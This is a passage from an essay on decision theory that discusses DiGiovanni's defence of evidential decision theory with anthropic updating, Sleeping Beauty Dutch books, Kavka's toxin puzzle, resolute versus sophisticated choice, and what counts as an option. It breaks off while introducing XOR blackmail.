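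This has some merit. If the coin landed tails, the two waking bets earned her $10.20 and the Sunday bet cost her $14.90. If it landed heads, the Sunday bet earned $15.20 and the waking bet cost $19.90. Either way, she made money on at least one bet. Refusing the Sunday bet would have removed the certainty of a loss, but it would have slightly worsened her average result, from −$4.70 to −$4.85. The certain loss makes the case vivid, but judged from Sunday, she loses money because of the waking bet, which she would have accepted even if nobody had offered her anything beforehand.

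The claim that she has nothing to regret is harder to accept. She knew the researchers' whole plan on Sunday and still knows it when she wakes, so they never exploit information that she lacks. Conitzer regards this as perhaps the best sign that falling for such a Dutch book shows some degree of irrationality. He contrasts it with a Dutch book against thirders that works only if the bookie knows it is Monday. DiGiovanni's position has a precedent in Brian Hedden's time-slice rationality, which judges a person's successive selves much as it would judge separate people.

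### Beliefs that never pay rent

DiGiovanni traces the case against the EDT thirder to a view he calls pragmatism about anthropics. Its main principle, "Beliefs Should Pay Rent", is that you should endorse an updating rule if and only if you use it and the resulting decisions meet attractive standards, such as avoiding Dutch books. Using the rule at a given time means taking the action with the highest expected utility under the probabilities it gives you. A second principle is that a rule that fails this test in some situations has nothing else in its favour.

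Beauty wakes, concludes that heads has a probability of 1/3, and then behaves exactly as a halfer would. The complaint is that forming this new belief seems pointless if she planned on Sunday never to bet on it.

DiGiovanni's first answer, that Beauty uses her beliefs whenever she has a decision to make, fits this case well enough. If a nurse offers her a wager that the form does not cover, she will decide as a thirder. A Beauty who never had the chance to sign will act on her updated belief straight away. It would be strange to require people to act on each of their beliefs on every occasion, even when they have nothing to choose.

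A critic can take this further by widening the form to cover every bet anyone might offer. DiGiovanni replies that beliefs do not need to be justified by bets at all. He imagines someone who makes only one decision in her life, so that nobody could run a Dutch book against her and nothing would average out in the long run. He thinks she should still have views about what is likely, and suggests that beliefs are basic to being an agent, who checks them against principles of good reasoning and then acts on them. He adds that pragmatists already rely on such principles when they choose their priors, for instance by preferring simple hypotheses, and that it is unclear why they should ignore them when choosing how to update.

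This seems a good reply to the general claim that idle beliefs are empty, but it leaves open whether 1/3 is the right belief for Beauty to have.

Another objection is that the EDT thirder is dynamically inconsistent. She ignores SIA when she has committed herself and follows it when she has not, and the critic says she should follow it without a commitment only if she would also follow it with one. DiGiovanni answers that she has different options in the two situations, so she can act differently in them without being inconsistent. The critic has again assumed the unrestricted reading.

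That addresses the comparison between the two Beauties, but not dynamic consistency in decision theorists' usual sense. The committed Beauty satisfies this requirement trivially, since she has no later choice about the waking bet. The uncommitted Beauty violates it, because the plan she judged best on Sunday was to refuse. The restricted reading does not remove this violation. DiGiovanni accepts the violation and says he sees no reason for her to decide as though it were still Sunday. A critic might insist, as a basic principle, that decisions ought to be optimal by some prior. DiGiovanni does not claim to refute this principle, but points out that a Dutch book then adds little to the argument.

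*Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) takes the opposite side for at least some agents. It argues that an artificial agent, or a team with a common goal, should judge each action by its effect on ex ante utility, even though forgetfulness prevents it from controlling its whole policy at once. One reason is that an agent who calculates her utility from her current situation onwards may need beliefs about being in a situation that her own strategy makes impossible, and the formula then divides by zero. The ex ante calculation avoids this problem. The paper recommends which quantity to maximise, and people could accept that recommendation while agreeing with DiGiovanni that a foreclosed action is not an option.

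### Whether the disagreement is about anthropics

If Beauty were an EDT halfer, Briggs's waking bet would be worth −$4.85 to her. She would refuse it even without the form, so the form would foreclose nothing she wanted, and the restricted and unrestricted readings would not differ. SIA therefore creates the conflict between Sunday's plan and Monday's choice, but it has no bearing on which reading is right. Halfers and thirders alike may hold either view of whether foreclosed actions count.

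In defence of updating, DiGiovanni splits the probability of "I observe x", given a world, into the probability that I exist in that world and the probability that, if I do, I am one of the observers who see x. Suppose that being "me" means having some first-person point of view, and that without further information this is equally likely to be the view of any observer in the world. The second probability is then the fraction of the world's observers who see x. If the probability that I exist in a world is also proportional to its number of observers, the product of the two is proportional to the number of observers who see x, which is the SIA rule.

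Each supposition is open to doubt. DiGiovanni grants some merit to the alternative view that I am guaranteed to be whoever I am, which leads to the halfers' minimal rule. He also takes seriously the idea that my existence was assured in any world with the right conditions for it. Combined with the equal chances, this idea gives a rule under which only the fraction matters. That rule also leads an EDT agent into a Dutch book, though with a different arrangement of bets.

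I think most readers will find his objection to choosing between these rules by looking at the bets more convincing. The same waking bet is harmless to a thirder who follows causal decision theory. If Dutch books settled what Beauty should believe, she would have to set her probability of heads according to how convinced she was by EDT, which is irrelevant to how the coin landed.

A case due to the researcher Paul Christiano, which DiGiovanni discusses, pulls in the other direction. Christiano starts out 50% confident in some mathematical statement. A calculator that is right 99% of the time tells him that it is true, and somebody offers him a bet on it. He thinks it obvious that he should bet as though he were 99% confident. But suppose that the universe contains many copies of him with calculators like his, all facing the same offer, and that he cares equally about what each of them wins.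 Let the bet pay $1 if the statement is true and cost $999 if it is false. At 99% confidence a single bet of this kind has an expected value of about −$9. An EDT agent who has updated to 99% also takes into account how many copies are betting along with him. For every hundred copies, 99 see the answer "true" if the statement is true, and one does if it is false:

0.99 × 99 × $1 − 0.01 × 1 × $999 ≈ $88

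He accepts for the same reason Beauty does. Nobody in this case has lost any memories, and the evidence is ordinary, so it is hard to dismiss the double counting as peculiar to cases involving sleeping drugs.

The drawback of this remedy is that he has to say a nearly infallible calculator has not changed his mind. With enough copies, somebody sees "true" on a calculator whether or not the statement is true, so the minimal rule discards neither possibility and he stays at 50%. His bets are still correct, because EDT supplies the factor of 99 by itself.

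### When EDT is optimal without the update

For the simple bets above, it is easy to check that an EDT halfer does what is best ex ante. She values the waking bet by adding up P(w) × N × X, which is exactly its contribution to the value of her policy. Caspar Oesterheld and Conitzer proved a more general result of this kind in a 2024 paper. As DiGiovanni understands their proof, it requires two conditions:

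- The agents who are in exactly my epistemic situation are the same ones whose actions match mine.
- I care about what happens to those agents as much as about what happens to me.

Conitzer's earlier paper contains a Dutch book that works because the first condition fails. The researchers now always wake Beauty on both days, in a coloured room, and she still forgets Monday by Tuesday. One coin decides whether Monday's room is white or black. Another decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. On Sunday she can pay 20 for a bet that returns 42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Each time she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay 24 for a bet that returns 33 if Tuesday's room is the opposite colour. If she accepts everything, these are her results:

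| Rooms (each pair has a 1/4 chance) | Sunday bet | Waking bets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, then grey | +22 | −24 | −2 |
| White, then black | −20 | +9 and +9 | −2 |
| Black, then white | −20 | +9 and +9 | −2 |
| Black, then grey | +22 | −24 | −2 |

Suppose she wakes in a white room. That rules out the last row, and each of the other three contains one white awakening. Halfers and thirders both give each of these rows a probability of 1/3, so she thinks it 2/3 likely that the colours are opposite. Conitzer argues that, because the bets and the colours are symmetrical, accepting in a white room is strong evidence that she would accept in a black one. She therefore expects to win 9 twice in the two rows with opposite colours. The waking bet is worth 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4, so she takes it. Beforehand, always taking it is worth 1/2 × 18 − 1/2 × 24 = −3. A causal agent counts only one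 win of 9, values the bet at −2 and refuses.

Conitzer explains that she judges her behaviour in black rooms by a biased sample. Three of the four rows contain a black room, and betting there loses money in one of them. Seeing white walls rules out that row, so the only black-room bets left in her calculation are profitable.

Beauty could avoid the loss by treating her choice in a white room as no evidence about what she would do in a black one. Conitzer thinks this is unreasonable. If we see someone being kind to a person on her left, we become more confident that she would be kind to a person on her right, unless we know of a relevant difference. And if a brain scan had shown that the colour of the walls didn't affect Beauty's decisions, it would be absurd for her to treat her choices in the two rooms as unrelated.

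Conitzer also gives a version without the memory loss. Two Beauties have identical psychologies and share a bank account. One wakes only in white rooms and the other only in black. If they follow EDT and cannot communicate, the same bets cost them the same sum. He is more cautious about calling a pair of people irrational, but notes that these two, unlike the prisoners in the Prisoner's Dilemma, want exactly the same thing.

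This case is a better test of the restricted reading than Briggs's, because nobody disputes the probabilities. An EDT halfer who could commit on Sunday would bind herself to take only the first bet, worth 1 on average, and would then wake up preferring to take the second. Anyone who holds that EDT must rank foreclosed actions must fault her too. DiGiovanni uses the case to make the related point that giving up SIA does not guarantee that an EDT agent will meet the standard of always doing what was optimal in advance.

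He adapts a thought experiment by Carlsmith to illustrate failures of the other condition. God flips a coin in front of ten people whose eyes are closed. On heads, one of them, chosen at random, gets a red jacket, and on tails they all do. Everyone in a red jacket may then accept a deal that pays $6 on heads and costs $1 on tails. If someone in a red jacket still assigns heads a probability of 1/2 and cares only about her own money, she values the deal at 1/2 × 6 − 1/2 × 1 = $2.50. But before the coin toss she had only a one-in-twenty chance of winning the $6, so a policy of accepting was worth 0.05 × 6 − 0.5 × 1 = −$0.20.

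Under SIA, she would think heads only 1/11 likely and value the deal at 1/11 × 6 − 10/11 × 1, or about −$0.36. She would refuse it, as she would have wished beforehand. So if people should hold whatever beliefs make EDT optimal ex ante, a selfish person should adopt SIA and an altruistic one should avoid it. DiGiovanni takes this as more evidence that beliefs should not be chosen this way.

Even where both conditions seem to hold, an EDT agent may need a commitment to reach the best policy. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, study EDT with a generalised form of halving, and causal decision theory with a generalised form of thirding, as alternatives to optimising the whole policy. The EDT agent in this literature controls her behaviour at every point where she has the same information, but not where her information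 differs. Suppose Beauty always wakes in a red room on Monday and a blue one on Tuesday. She wins $10 if she presses a button in both rooms, $1 if she presses it in neither, and nothing if she presses it in just one. If she treats her choices in the two rooms as unrelated and expects not to press in the other, she does best not to press in this one. She can therefore end up with only $1, although on Sunday she could have committed to pressing in both rooms and won $10.

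Causal decision theorists can tune their beliefs in a similar way. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) ask whether a causal agent's beliefs about where she is can lead her to the ex ante optimal policy, meaning the one she would have wanted to commit to at some earlier point. Take a version of Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 75% of the time. The predictor can achieve this accuracy by tossing a coin, filling the opaque box at random on heads, and on tails simulating the agent and copying the simulation's choice. An agent who cannot tell whether she is the simulation is in much the same position as Beauty. If she reasons as a thirder, she assigns a probability of 1/3 to being the simulation, in which case taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million. Taking one box is then better on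 causal grounds by 1/3 × 1,000,000 − 2/3 × 1,000, or about $333,000.

Cooper and colleagues extend this method to many other problems, including some without literal simulations. The method fails in some cases where an arbitrarily small change in the agent's policy would cause a sudden jump in the behaviour of whatever depends on that policy. In those cases, no reasonable way of assigning the beliefs always works, but an agent able to commit beforehand would choose the best policy.

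### Commitments that come too late

Beauty's form protects her because she signs it before she updates. If the researchers gave it to her only after she woke, she would value refusing the waking bets at zero and accepting them at 17 cents, so she would not sign. She might instead sign a form that bound her to accept them.

The timing came up in the discussion under *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*. A reader suggested that agents who foresee conflicts with their future selves will want to make themselves updateless. Most agents would then eventually descend from ones that had stopped updating, which the reader thought would be odd if updating were correct. DiGiovanni agreed that such an agent should make herself updateless, but only with respect to the beliefs she has at the time. She can still use everything she has learned up to then, including anthropic evidence. He added that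 our predecessors did not bind us, so it is unsurprising that what is best for us differs from what is best for agents whose predecessors bound them.

Commitment is therefore a limited defence when the distorting evidence is present from the start. Suppose someone who cares only about a charity can give it $20, or spend the $20 on a lottery ticket with a 2% chance of winning the charity $500. The ticket is worth $10 on average. She also owns a machine that she can set to make 999 copies of her, in exactly her present state of mind, if the ticket wins. If she buys the ticket and sets the machine, then under SIA winning has a weight of 0.02 × 1,000 and losing has a weight of 0.98 × 1. She becomes 95% confident of winning, values the plan at about $477, and goes ahead with it.

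DiGiovanni calls behaviour like this managing the anthropic news. He admits that it is very counterintuitive, but thinks it is no different in kind from other verdicts that defenders of EDT accept, such as paying in XOR blackmail. The cases do at least differ in how much commitment can help. She would have been safe if she had bound herself the day before, in a state of mind the machine was not going to copy. If the machine could copy that state too, she would have noticed that signing the form made her less likely to be one of a thousand winners, and would not have signed it.

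## The toxin puzzle: an intention that leaves the action open

Homer's Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens sing, but fears that their song will lure him into danger. He tells his companions to tie him to the mast of his ship and keep him there however hard he tries to get free. Once he hears the song, he wants to steer towards it, but he cannot reach the helm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) contrasts this use of force with incentives, which make it worthwhile for a person to follow her earlier plan.

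On the restricted reading, Ulysses can follow EDT at the mast. He can struggle, shout at the crew or listen quietly, and EDT compares only those options. On the unrestricted reading, he fails to follow EDT for as long as the ship stays on course, though he cannot turn it. His later wishes conflict with his plan because the song changes his utilities, which the derivation of W held fixed.

Few commitments physically restrain a person as a rope does. People usually just form an intention, and it is unclear whether an intention removes any of their options.

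### A million dollars for an intention

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines a billionaire who offers someone a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do her no lasting harm. He will pay her $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner, which she trusts completely, will detect whether she does. She does not have to drink the toxin to be paid. By the afternoon the money will either be in her account or not, and she is free to change her mind.

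She would gladly be ill for a day to become a millionaire, but she realizes that she will have no reason to drink once the bank has paid her. She considers forming the intention tonight and dropping it after midnight, but someone with that plan doesn't intend to drink and, as Kavka remarks, at most intends to form that intention.

Her son, a Pentagon strategist, suggests that she bind herself. She could promise to drink the toxin to somebody who would never release her from the promise, or sign a contract giving everything she owns to her least favourite political party if she doesn't drink it. She could also hire a hitman to kill her if she fails. These are all penalties because, if she instead arranged for friends to pour the toxin down her throat, she would expect to swallow it, but it is doubtful that she would intend to drink it. But the billionaire's terms forbid outside incentives,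 along with hypnosis and deliberate forgetting, so she has only her own resolve.

Kavka concludes that people cannot intend things at will, any more than they can believe things at will. He takes an intention to be a disposition to act that rests on reasons for acting, just as a belief rests on evidence. The woman would be paid a million dollars for intending to drink the toxin, but she has no reason to drink it, so on his view she cannot form the intention.

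To put this in EDT's terms, suppose that she would pay $10,000 to avoid the day of illness. If she finds the million in her account, then in the afternoon:

V(drink) = 1,000,000 − 10,000 = 990,000

V(don't drink) = 1,000,000

If she finds nothing, the values are −10,000 and 0. An updateful EDT agent leaves the vial alone in both cases.

In Kavka's story, she remembers Newcomb's problem and looks for evidence that earlier recipients won the million only when they went on to drink, but she learns that nobody has had the offer before. Even a perfect record would be of no use to an updateful agent who had seen her bank balance, because drinking would no longer be evidence about the money. The record would matter only if she had to choose without looking. She would then value drinking at $990,000 and not drinking at $0, so she would be better off not checking her balance before she chose.

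The calculation is different ex ante. If the scanner detects an intention in exactly those people who would go through with it, a policy of drinking after being paid is worth $990,000 and a policy of not drinking is worth nothing. The agent's chance of being paid depends on what she would do afterwards, so the problem lacks fixed odds. An updateless EDT agent drinks, and because she can foresee this, she has no difficulty intending to.

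The scanner doesn't need to be perfect. Wapner (2024) analyses the puzzle with a lie detector that can err, and reports estimates that current methods are 70 to 80% accurate. At 80%, someone who falsely claims to have the intention can expect 0.2 × $1,000,000 = $200,000. Someone who has it and always follows through can expect 0.8 × $1,000,000 − $10,000 = $790,000.

### What the intention does to the alternative

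The puzzle poses a dilemma for anyone who treats intentions as commitments. If the woman's intention made it impossible for her not to drink, then on the restricted reading drinking would be her only option in the afternoon, and she would satisfy EDT trivially. On the unrestricted reading, she would be $10,000 short. But Kavka stipulates that she is free to change her mind, so her intention does not make drinking inevitable.

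If the intention leaves the alternative open, an agent who follows EDT will not drink the toxin, and at midnight she knows this. Whether she can still form the intention depends on what intending requires. Hedden (2012) sets out several views in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*. According to Michael Bratman, a person can decide to do anything unless she believes she would not do it even if she decided to. A stricter view requires her to believe that she would do it if she decided to. On both views, an EDT agent who understands herself cannot decide to drink the toxin.

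Elizabeth Anscombe thought that people could make decisions they did not expect to carry out. A prisoner on his way to an interrogation may decide not to betray his comrades, although he knows that he will crack under torture. If that is possible, perhaps the woman can decide at midnight to drink, collect the million, and decide the next day not to drink. An EDT agent would approve of both of her decisions. But her case is not much like the prisoner's, because he has a reason to stay silent and expects to be too weak to act on it, while she has no reason to drink and expects to realize this.

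Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, observes that philosophers usually take the puzzle to reveal metaphysical or rational constraints on forming intentions, but disagree about what these are. If the constraint is metaphysical and the woman cannot form the intention, then forming it was never one of her options, and she did not violate EDT by going without the million. If the constraint is rational, so that she could form the intention but would be irrational to do so, then forming it is an available act worth about a million dollars, and the charge of irrationality must come from something other than EDT.

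### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Theorists of dynamic choice distinguish three ways of dealing with a plan one will later want to abandon. A naive, or myopic, chooser picks whatever plan looks best now without asking whether she will carry it out. A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will do later and picks the best plan among those she would actually follow. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and keeps to it, even when she would choose something else if starting afresh. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, Edward McClennen, who defends resolute choice, contrasts myopic and sophisticated choice in connection with an article by the economist Robert Strotz.

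A naive Ulysses expects to enjoy the song and continue home, but wrecks his ship on the rocks. A sophisticated Ulysses asks to be tied to the mast. A resolute Ulysses hears the song without being tied, wants to turn the ship, and stays on course anyway.

In the toxin case, their results are:

| Chooser | At midnight | In the afternoon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Intends to drink | Doesn't drink | $1,000,000 |
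| Sophisticated | Cannot intend to drink | Doesn't drink | $0 |
| Resolute | Intends to drink | Drinks | $990,000 |

The naive chooser does best only because she fails to think ahead. She assumes she must drink the toxin to earn the money, sincerely plans to, and sees her mistake after the bank has paid. Nobody who understands the puzzle can copy her. An updateful EDT agent who understands it is a sophisticated chooser. If the billionaire allowed penalties, she would pay up to $990,000 to have one imposed on her.

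Sophisticated and resolute choosers disagree about separability, the principle that a choice should depend only on what lies ahead. Under this principle, an agent at a decision point chooses as she would if the whole problem had started there. The past still matters because it determines what she knows, what she can do and what will follow if she does it. But once these are settled, having planned to do something gives her no further reason to do it.

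Suppose two people each have a million dollars in the bank and a vial of toxin in front of them. One was paid because she intended to drink it, and the other because the scanner malfunctioned. Their options and prospects are the same, so separability requires the same choice from both. Under resolute choice, however, the woman who planned to drink should drink, and the one who benefited from the malfunction should pour the toxin away.

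The restricted reading respects separability. Suppose the concertgoer who signed away her right to sell has a neighbour whose ticket was never transferable. After the singer cancels, each holds a ticket worth $20 and can only keep it. On the restricted reading, neither makes a mistake on Friday. The signature affects the verdict only by changing which options remain.

The unrestricted reading treats the two ticket holders differently. Without the form, the signer could have sold her ticket, so she is $40 short, while her neighbour has done as well as possible. The assessment of Friday's conduct therefore depends on an option that disappeared on Monday. People may have other reasons for accepting the unrestricted reading, but they cannot defend it as a way of keeping the past out of present decisions.

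The restricted reading is therefore not a form of resolute choice. It implies that Ulysses is not irrational for failing to steer toward the Sirens while he is tied to the mast, because he can't. But if he is free at the helm and only his intention holds him back, steering toward them is still an option, and the restricted reading gives him no reason to keep to his intention.

### The argument for keeping one's resolve

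McClennen and David Gauthier think that the resolute chooser is right to drink the toxin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents their argument as one about ways of deliberating. A rational person acts according to whichever way of deliberating best serves her concerns. Someone who chooses, on each occasion, the action that best serves her concerns gets nothing from the billionaire, while someone who sticks to plans she did well to adopt gets the million and a day of illness. The second way of deliberating serves her better, so she should use it, and it requires her to drink.

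McClennen's concern extends beyond the toxin puzzle. In *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules* (1993), he argues that people often stand to gain by treating the rules of a shared practice as real constraints on their choices. The standard theory requires them to treat a rule as only a maxim, so they have to settle for a second-best outcome.

The argument depends on the step from a good procedure to the individual acts it prescribes. Derek Parfit attacks this step with the example of two people on a desert island who can read each other's dispositions. One habitually threatens to set off a bomb, hoping to enslave the other. The victim protects himself by becoming disposed to ignore threats, which he has good reason to expect will be best for him. Then, in a momentary lapse, the threatener says he will blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. If it is rational to act on any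 disposition that it was rational to acquire, the victim should refuse, even though he knows they will both die. *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit 2001) reports that Gauthier once accepted this conclusion but later revised his view.

The toxin is an easier case for Gauthier than the bomb because the woman who drinks it is still far better off than if she had never formed the plan. But she would be even better off if she left the vial alone, and she knows this when she picks it up. Mele (1996), in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, criticises both Gauthier's and McClennen's accounts of the connection between rationally intending an action and rationally doing it. People disagree about whether drinking is rational, and those who find it plainly irrational count this result against the theory of resolve.

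An EDT agent can accept much of the argument. Before midnight, she would take a pill that made her resolute, since taking it is worth $990,000. But she cannot accept that, if she has taken no such pill, having had good reason to become resolute gives her a reason to drink.

Bratman takes a position between the two camps. In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (2009), he starts from the idea that people settle on partial plans in advance, fill them in as they go along, and rely on them to coordinate with themselves and others. Alberts, in *Bratman on Intending*, summarises Bratman's objections to the alternatives. Resolution is too strict, because it can prevent people from acting on a new evaluation of their options. Sophistication cannot explain why people should sometimes keep to an intention despite their present evaluation.

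Bratman proposes that a planner should consider how she will see things at the end of her plan, and should generally avoid changing it in ways she will come to regret. Suppose someone wants to save for retirement but, each time she gets paid, prefers to spend the money on one more small luxury. If she keeps giving in, she will reach old age with no savings and wish she had stuck to her plan, so she should stick to it.

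The same test gives the opposite answer for the toxin. If the woman abandons her plan, she will have a million dollars, a pleasant afternoon and nothing to regret. If she drinks, she will regret a day of pointless illness. Since she can foresee this, she has no more chance of forming the intention than a sophisticated chooser does. The concertgoer who merely resolved to keep her ticket is in the same position, because after the singer cancels, she will regret keeping a ticket she could have sold for $60.

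In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman describes another way an intention can govern what someone does. Often she keeps the intention without weighing whether to reconsider it, because she has sensible habits about when to reopen a question. A person with such habits may never face a decision, in the ordinary sense, about selling her ticket. That looks promising for the restricted reading, but it helps little with anyone who does consider the question, as a woman holding the vial of toxin probably does. Bratman limits his defence of these habits to avoid what J. J. C. Smart called rule-worship, which means obeying a rule when one can see that breaking it would be better.

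### Which actions are options

Whether a resolution can remove an option depends partly on what options are. Hedden rejects the simplest answer, that they are the things an agent is able to do, because of cases like Jane's. Jane is a hiker who comes to a fast-flowing creek. She is able to ford it, and fording it would be best, but she seriously doubts that she can. It would be strange to call her irrational for turning back.

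If the option she evaluates is fording the creek, EDT's formula cannot account for her doubts, because the probability that she tries and is swept away is zero conditional on her getting across. Hedden therefore proposes that her options are decisions. She may decide to ford the creek and be swept away, and the expected utility of the decision includes that risk.

He argues that any acceptable account of options must satisfy three requirements. An agent must be able to take each of her options, she must believe that she can, and any two agents with the same beliefs and desires must have the same options. He thinks decisions meet all three, because what someone can decide depends only on her state of mind.

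This theory belongs with Hedden's time-slice view of rationality. On this view, a momentary stage of a person can make a decision but cannot carry out a sequence of actions, so a sequence cannot be rational or irrational. Hedden's example is Professor Procrastinate, who is invited to write an article. It would be best to accept and write it, but he expects that if he accepts he will never write it, which would be worse than declining. Hedden concludes that he should decide to decline. If he is weak-willed, he may be open to criticism for lacking control over his later selves, but his present decision is correct. The same defence applies to the woman in Kavka's puzzle, who failed to earn the million dollars.

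Under this theory, the concertgoer who signed the form is safe on either of two views of decisions. She knows on Friday that a decision to sell would be ineffective, so on Bratman's view she cannot make one, and selling is no longer one of her options. On the more permissive view associated with Anscombe, she can still decide to sell, but she would keep the ticket anyway, so that decision is worth $20, the same as deciding to keep it.

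However, her belief in the lock removes the option, rather than the lock itself. Suppose the venue had lost her form, so that she could sell her ticket but was sure that she could not. She would have the same beliefs and desires, and therefore the same options. Hedden would not fault her for keeping the ticket. This seems right, though it means that a commitment can remove an action from someone's options without preventing her from taking it.

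Schwarz counts a decision as available if some possible variation in the agent's beliefs and desires would lead her to make it. On this account, she can perform an act if some available decision would bring it about. Ulysses cannot steer towards the Sirens, because no change in what he thinks or wants would loosen the rope. The woman in Kavka's puzzle can refuse the toxin, because wanting to be well would be enough to make her refuse. Her resolution to drink it doesn't remove that option, since a resolution consists of attitudes, which are among the things allowed to vary.

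Schwarz leaves open whether, for someone with severe arachnophobia, wanting to touch the spider on the wall is a possible variation of her desires. If it isn't, a sufficiently deep aversion can remove an option. An agent who could give herself a comparable aversion to leaving the toxin in its vial would then have removed the option of not drinking it by psychological means. Most people's deliberate resolve seems to fall well short of this.

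Mullen (2018), in *Options for Decision Theory*, agrees that options are typically decisions, but requires the agent to be certain that she can make them. Like Hedden, he determines her options from her own perspective. In puzzling cases where she is unsure whether she can decide, he takes her options to be counterfactual propositions rather than actions. Someone who suspects that her resolve has left her unable to choose otherwise would be in this position.

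These accounts agree that deciding not to drink is an option for the woman who has the million and knows she is free to change her mind, whatever she intended at midnight.

### Actions that the agent is certain not to take

There may seem to be a quicker argument for the restricted reading. Mullen states EDT with the usual ratio definition of conditional probability, which turns the formula into:

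V(A) = Σ [P(O and A) / P(A)] × U(O)

If the agent is certain that she will not do A, then P(A) = 0. Since P(O and A) cannot be larger than P(A), every fraction in the sum is 0/0, and V(A) is undefined. So when the concertgoer is sure that her form prevents a sale, V(sell) is undefined, yet the unrestricted reading requires her to compare it with the value of keeping her ticket.

The trouble with this argument is that someone can be certain of what she will do without being bound to do it. A ticket holder who has signed nothing may be so sure of her resolve that she gives selling a probability of zero. The formula then leaves the value of selling undefined for her too, although the buyer is waiting with $60 and nothing prevents her from selling. If an undefined value were enough to remove an action from her options, she could avoid having to compare it with the alternatives just by being certain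 she wouldn't do it.

If the woman in the toxin puzzle somehow became certain that she would drink, V(don't drink) would be undefined in the afternoon, and she would have no other value to compare with that of drinking. She would drink, and her certainty would prove correct. She would also have been right if she had been certain that she would not drink, since V(drink) would then have been undefined. She could therefore do either, depending on which she was certain of, without comparing the two actions.

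Mullen's statement of decision theory rules out one version of this problem. It considers only the beliefs an agent has before she chooses, so she cannot justify a choice by the certainty that comes from making it. But the resolute ticket holder made up her mind on Monday, so her beliefs before Friday's choice already reflect that decision.

In the discussion under *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, DiGiovanni lends some support to the quick argument. He suggests that something is making a decision insofar as it is uncertain what it will do and selects its behaviour by a process that can be modelled well as goal-directed. This supports his view that the concertgoer with the form has nothing to decide about selling. But it would also imply that the ticket holder with the unshakeable resolve has nothing to decide, and few people would want to excuse her for that reason. DiGiovanni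 made the remark briefly, as a point about what agents are, and noted that there was more to say. His main argument about Beauty depends on commitments making actions unavailable, which is a stronger condition than her being sure that she won't take them.

There are also technical reasons not to rest much on the zero. A theorist who treats conditional probability as basic, instead of defining it as a ratio, can assign a value to an action that has no chance of happening. And according to Schwarz, many prominent Bayesians think that nobody should be completely certain of a contingent proposition in the first place. A careful concertgoer would allow some small probability p that the venue's system fails and she sells the ticket. The ratio is then well defined, and since every sale brings her $60:

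V(sell) = (p × 60) / p = $60

The answer is the same whether p is one half or one in a billion. If only a probability of exactly zero removed an action from the list, a nearly perfect lock would remove nothing, and keeping the ticket would be worth $40 less to its holder than the best action on the list.

### A lock that holds nine times in ten

The difficulty lies in treating the sale itself as the option. Suppose that the venue's system blocks 90% of the transfers it is supposed to block, and that the concertgoer cannot tell in advance whether it will block hers. She can ask for a transfer, but she cannot simply choose to make one. If an unsuccessful request costs her nothing:

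V(request a transfer) = 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 20 = $24

Keeping the ticket without asking is worth $20, so an agent who follows EDT makes the request. If she doesn't, she falls $4 short on the restricted reading. On the unrestricted reading she falls $40 short, because without the form she could have sold the ticket for certain.

If the venue charges a $5 fee for each request, whether or not it succeeds, the request is worth $19 and she should keep the ticket. Someone who evaluated the sale instead of the request would value it at $55 and go ahead, ignoring the nine in ten chance of paying $5 without selling the ticket. This is the same mistake as ignoring the current when deciding whether to ford the creek.

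Schwarz describes options like this in his discussion of a robot that may fail to move when it sends a command to its motors. If the robot assigns a probability of 0.2 to something getting in its way, its option is a gamble between moving left with probability 0.8 and staying where it is with probability 0.2, rather than simply moving left. The concertgoer's request is likewise a gamble, with a one in ten chance of ending in a sale.

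With no fee and a lock that works with probability r, the request is worth 60 − 40r dollars. As the lock becomes more reliable, this value falls steadily from $60 to the $20 she gets by keeping the ticket, with no jump when r reaches 1. At that point she loses nothing by keeping the ticket, whether we say that she can still make a futile request or that she has no decision to make. This steady decline supports the restricted reading better than the undefined value does, because it does not depend on whether anyone is ever completely certain.

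The method works less well for a commitment that prevents the decision itself. Schwarz considers someone who suspects that a demon is watching her brain and will strike her down if he sees that she is about to decide to turn left. This seems an excellent reason not to turn left. But if she does decide to turn left, there was no demon to stop her, so the probability of being struck down given that decision is zero, and the formula again leaves out the danger. Schwarz is inclined to restrict decision theory to agents who have full control over their decisions, but admits that excluding someone who merely suspects she lacks it is more worrying. The restriction would also exclude an agent who had modified herself in a way that might stop her from deciding to sell.

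Where the agent does control her decisions, looking at them separates imperfect locks from imperfect resolutions. Suppose the concertgoer whose lock holds nine times in ten thinks there is an even chance that she will request a transfer. Her probability of selling is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. A friend with an identical ticket has signed nothing, but has resolved not to sell and thinks there is a 5% chance that she will give in. Each has a buyer offering $60:

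| Commitment | Probability of selling | V(sell) | V(decide to sell) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock that holds 90% of the time | 0.05 | $60 | $24 |
| Resolution with a 5% chance of giving in | 0.05 | $60 | $60 |

If selling is the option, the formula gives both women the same figures. The figures differ when the women evaluate the decision to sell, because that decision would usually fail for the concertgoer and always succeed for her friend. The friend's 5% is a prediction of her choice. If she keeps her ticket, she gives up $40 she could have had by changing her mind.

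## The blackmail letter: evidence that arrives after the commitment

When the singer cancelled, the form that the concertgoer had signed cost her $40. In XOR blackmail, an agent who has bound herself receives evidence that seems to put a million dollars at stake. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares describe a homeowner who hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would do $1,000,000 of damage. A greedy predictor, known for his honesty, finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. He sends the letter only if exactly one of these statements is true:

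- The house has no termites, and she will pay when she gets the letter.
- The house has termites, and she will not pay when she gets the letter.

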